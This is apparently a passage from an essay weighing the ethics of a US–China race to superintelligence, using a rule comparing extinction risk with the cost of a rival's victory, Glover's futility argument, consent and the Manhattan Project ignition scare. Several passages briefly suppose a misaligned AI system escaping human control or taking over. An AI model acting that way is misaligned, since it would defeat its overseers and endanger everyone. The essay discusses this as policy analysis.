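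A better reply is that the agreement would be bad. If China could cheat, the chance of catastrophe under an agreement might be 12 per cent instead of 3, and the chance of a Chinese victory 60 per cent instead of 40. Racing would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and lower the chance of a Chinese victory by 30, so it would be the better choice for anyone whose *D* was under 10*L*. The case for an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether each side can verify that the other is keeping it.

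Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position through a series of payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. These numbers only rank the outcomes. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers it brings, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0.

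They decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no government is ever in that position, because rivals respond to what they see and are less likely to race if the other side holds back. In a footnote they add that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's domination, which would make racing look worse than their tables show. This is true when racing is compared with an agreement, but the point is weaker when racing is compared with holding back alone. The rival's system could also cause extinction, so the 0 for holding back while the rival races would have to fall too.

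### What the winner would gain

*L* is large only if coming second means lasting subjection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that it does, then question it. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to expect that at some level the leader could overpower anyone a single level behind. But overpowering a rival may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and theft or sabotage could keep the leader from opening one. When the paper appeared in 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

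An intelligence explosion might give one country a large lead over its rivals anyway. But control over AI would be hardest to keep then, and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a country cannot dominate anyone with a system it does not control. Solving alignment would remove only one of the five routes to catastrophe they list, a takeover by a misaligned system. Coups, preventive wars, a breakdown of institutions and a gradual handover of power to AI could all still happen, some of them long after someone had won the race.

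Advocates also tend to assume that victory would let the United States shape the world as it wants. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of the race at Convergence Analysis, separates the question of whether the United States could achieve dominance from whether that would be good. He doubts that even a great advantage in power is enough for dominance, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A smaller advantage might lead to a stand-off like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons on both sides. Those wars are an imperfect guide, because a state with superintelligence might have means of persuasion and surveillance that no occupying army has had. Still, Mateusz is right that most advocates say little about what the United States would do after winning.

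If a narrow lead cannot give the United States dominance, it cannot give China dominance either. Doubts about the value of winning therefore also reduce *L*, because there is less to fear from losing.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that electricity, cars and computers hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. He thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it improved itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. He argues that humans would also be most likely to lose control in this scenario, because nobody could test the system at one level of ability before it reached a far higher one. He accuses advocates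 of racing of treating AI inconsistently, as an ordinary technology when they discuss alignment and as a decisive one when they discuss China.

The rule shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose racing always lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 20 percentage points, but raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 point if progress is gradual and 20 points if it is sudden. If progress is gradual, racing is justified when *D* is under 20*L*, but *L* is small because second place is tolerable. If progress is sudden, *L* is large, but racing is justified only when *D* is under *L*. Anyone who combines the small added danger of gradual progress with the large *L* of sudden progress will make racing look far more justified than it is in either case.

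Alexander wrote this before GPT-5 existed, and he doubted that a sudden leap was likely while computing power limited progress. AI systems now do much more of the work of building their successors, so his doubt is less convincing. His claim that everyone he knows who expects a sudden leap also expects doom is an even weaker argument, since Leopold Aschenbrenner expects very rapid self-improvement and thinks a careful leader could survive it. But the link between speed and danger doesn't depend on that claim.

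### Better dead than Red

Alexander goes further and doubts that it would matter much who won, as long as people kept control. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with superintelligence. He also expects so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard, and that choosing between them is not worth any added risk of extinction.

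Alexander's argument is too optimistic about absolute power. Fear of revolt is one reason for repression, but rulers have also persecuted people for religions, ways of life or opinions that threatened nobody. A ruler who did not fear the public would also have no need to please it. And every later ruler of a permanent regime would have to meet Alexander's standard, because a single bad one is enough to ruin it. His argument gives good reason to think that *L* could be much smaller than people assume, but it does not show that *L* is close to zero.

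The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

The slogan can mean that someone would accept some risk of death to avoid communist rule, or that they would prefer certain death to it. Many people have risked death for their freedom, and the slogan gets much of its appeal from this first view. Under the rule, the first view requires only that *L* is a substantial fraction of *D*, while the second requires *L* to be larger than *D*. Only people who hold the second view could reject the agreement in the table.

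A person who would rather die than live under a dictator can choose that for themselves, but extinction would impose the choice on everyone, including the 1.4 billion people who already live under the Chinese government and mostly want to go on living. An advocate of racing could reply that a permanent dictatorship with perfect surveillance might be far worse than China today. But *L* would be larger than *D* only if the dictatorship were so bad that most people under it would have been better off never existing. Aschenbrenner's fears about robotic armies and permanent rule do not establish that it would be that bad.

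### If I don't, someone else will

An engineer can use the futility reply about a job as easily as a president can about a country. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job.

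Glover notes that almost any crime could have the same defence, since someone will always take work as a hired killer. Yet the excuse is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the results are bad when enough people act in a certain way, but if no single act changes anything, a theory based only on results gives no grounds for condemning any of them.

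Glover first answers people who say their act makes only a tiny difference. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that tiny harms count as fractions of the harm they add up to, so each bandit has still taken the equivalent of a lunch.

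AI companies can make the bandits' mistake when they call their own contribution to the danger negligible because it is small compared with the total risk. If one company's work raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected death toll would be about eight million in a world of eight billion people.

The scientist's excuse is different, because a replacement would do the same research. People often answer it by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover rejects this answer, using a case that favours the racers. A state in a nuclear stand-off might decide to disarm because the world would be better if every state did. If no other state followed, the one that disarmed might be destroyed.

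Glover thinks looking at side effects is more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. A principled refusal may change colleagues' opinions, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without seeming hypocritical. Above all, one person's choice can start what Glover calls a spiral, as when people who sell a currency frighten others into selling too. Critics of the AI race describe a similar process, in which each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large side effect, even if somebody else is now doing his old job.

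Side effects do not always settle the question. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. He also has little sympathy for people who refuse only to avoid personal guilt. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers about to shoot twenty captives offer to free the other nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refused on principle would be putting his own integrity ahead of nineteen lives.

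A careful AI laboratory could compare itself to that visitor, because it usually claims that its replacement would be worse. If joining the race lowers the danger, Glover's reasoning supports joining. But the visitor knows what will happen either way, and his shot does not bring more soldiers to the village. A laboratory that joins a race has to guess how much safer it will make the outcome, then subtract the harm of speeding up the race.

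The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weakest between two governments. Glover's scientist cannot negotiate with every chemist who might take the job, but the United States and China each cite the other as the "someone else" and can negotiate directly. Even if neither country would change anything by stopping alone, that does not excuse refusing to discuss stopping together.

Fairness could also be a reason not to race while others are keeping an agreement against it. Glover sees nothing unfair in failing to contribute when this burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), lecture notes on his paper, replies that it can be unfair not to do one's part even if this makes no difference to the result. On this view, a country that secretly broke an agreement would wrong the others even if its project failed.

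### People who never agreed to the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim is harder to defend, because it is true only if the country's victory would be much better for the world as a whole.

Extinction is as bad for a Nigerian as for an American, but they may lose very different amounts if China wins. An American would exchange self-government for foreign rule, while a Nigerian would live under a foreign superpower either way and might care less which one. Suppose that a Chinese victory is half as bad as extinction for Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity, and a tenth as bad for everyone else. An American government that counted only its own citizens would set *D* at 2*L* and would race rather than hold back alone, even if holding back made the world safer. If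 the government counted everyone equally, the average loss from a Chinese victory would be 11.6 per cent of the loss from extinction. *D* would then be 8.6*L*, and the government should hold back.

Advocates might say they are defending Nigerians' freedom too. If a Chinese victory would be as bad for Nigerians as for Americans, counting everyone's interests would not change the conclusion. But advocates would have to show that it would be as bad, and they could start by asking Nigerians.

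Consent is a further problem that better estimates of *D* and *L* cannot solve. People impose risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving or flying planes over houses. Others usually accept this because the risks are small, nearly everyone benefits from the same freedom, and voters can change the rules. A race to superintelligence has none of these features for most of the people it endangers. They cannot move out of range or vote in American or Chinese elections, and nobody could compensate them afterwards.

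But consent cannot work as a simple veto, because every option imposes some risk on people who have not accepted it. If the United States holds back and China wins, people who never agreed to Chinese rule will have to live under it. One might answer that creating a danger is worse than failing to prevent one, so Washington is more responsible for what American companies build than for what Chinese ones do. Glover doubts that acts and omissions with equally foreseeable results differ morally in this way. If he is right, holding back alone needs as much justification as racing does.

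The lack of consent still counts in favour of an agreement, because more people could accept one and other countries could help write it. It also counts against the secrecy that racing encourages. A government that decides to run the risk can at least publish how large it thinks the danger is and why it accepts it, so that the people at risk can object.

### When extinction outweighs everything else

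If *D* includes everyone who might ever live, it is so large that any added chance of catastrophe seems to decide the question, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain.

A larger future increases the loss from extinction, *D*, and the loss from a rival's permanent dictatorship, *L*, in the same proportion, because both affect the same future people. Suppose that a life under the rival's rule is worth 60 per cent as much as a free one. If the rule never ends, *L* is 40 per cent of *D*, so *D* is 2.5*L*, whether the future holds ten billion people or ten trillion. If the dictatorship lasts for only 1 per cent of humanity's future, *L* is 0.4 per cent of *D*, so *D* is 250*L*.

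Anyone who values the far future therefore has to ask whether a dictatorship could last. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, because machines would not rebel against its ruler. But to last as long as humanity, a regime would have to survive every quarrel over succession, every fault in its machines and every change of mind by its rulers. Even a small chance of falling each century adds up over many centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a strong reason to put *D* well above *L*, though not infinitely far above it.

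A very large *D* also weakens the futility reply. If racing adds nothing to the danger, *D* is irrelevant. But if racing adds a tenth of a percentage point to the danger and lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 20 points, it is justified only if *D* is under 200*L*. The added danger is therefore too small to matter if *D* is 2.5*L*, but it is enough to rule out racing if *D* is 250*L*.

But nobody can estimate differences that small. Racing might raise the risk by a tenth of a point because haste causes mistakes, or lower it by as much because the rival is more careless. If *D* is large enough, the decision depends entirely on which guess is right. The same reasoning could justify bombing a rival's laboratories or putting every computer under surveillance, if someone thought this would lower the chance of extinction even slightly. A government would do better to act on differences in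 risk that it can support with evidence, and otherwise to decide on ordinary considerations such as peace, liberty and the needs of people now alive. Differences of 5 or 12 points, if they are real, matter even if extinction is only a few times worse than defeat.

### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb faced a smaller version of this choice. They feared that Germany would build one first, and some also feared that the heat of an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would burn the atmosphere.

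Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck about the fear that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. His view reverses the slogan "Better dead than Red", even though he had helped race against a regime at least as frightening as any in the AI debate.

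In the best-known version of the story, from Buck's 1959 article, Compton would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. If the bomb made a German victory 10 percentage points less likely, that limit would imply he thought extinction about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. The 15 per cent risk in the table is 50,000 times his limit.

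The number may not be real, however. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, remembered no remaining probability to compare with a limit. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, he said the physicist Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Buck was reporting a conversation years after the event, and "practically impossible" could easily have become a number by the time it appeared in a magazine. The attitude in Compton's remark is more reliable than the figure.

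In report LA-602, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. The losses were still larger, and they concluded, in a passage quoted by Inside Science, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable.

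The report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first test, so the scientists must have relied on earlier calculations when they went ahead. James Conant, a senior official who watched the explosion, recalled thinking for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Before continuing, these scientists made a pessimistic calculation that showed ignition to be practically impossible. Defenders of the AI race can point out that the scientists still lacked perfect certainty, were in the middle of a war, and were right to dismiss the danger. But no AI developer can make such a calculation for loss of control of a superintelligence, and several accept that the risk is substantial. The precedent supports taking a dangerous step after someone has shown it to be safe under unfavourable assumptions, but not because a rival might take it first. It is also not a model of consent, because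 a small group decided in secret for everyone alive.

The fear of losing proved much less accurate than the physics. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and its scientists had never managed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor. There had therefore been almost no chance of a German atomic victory for the race to prevent. The fear was reasonable in 1942, when nobody could have been sure of that, but by the end of 1944 captured documents had shown Allied investigators that Germany was far from building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the work continued with Japan as the target.

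The project's success also started a new race. As Mateusz notes, the project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. A government that races because of China could make a repeat less likely by stating in advance what evidence about China would make it slow down, and by assigning people outside its AI projects to look for that evidence.
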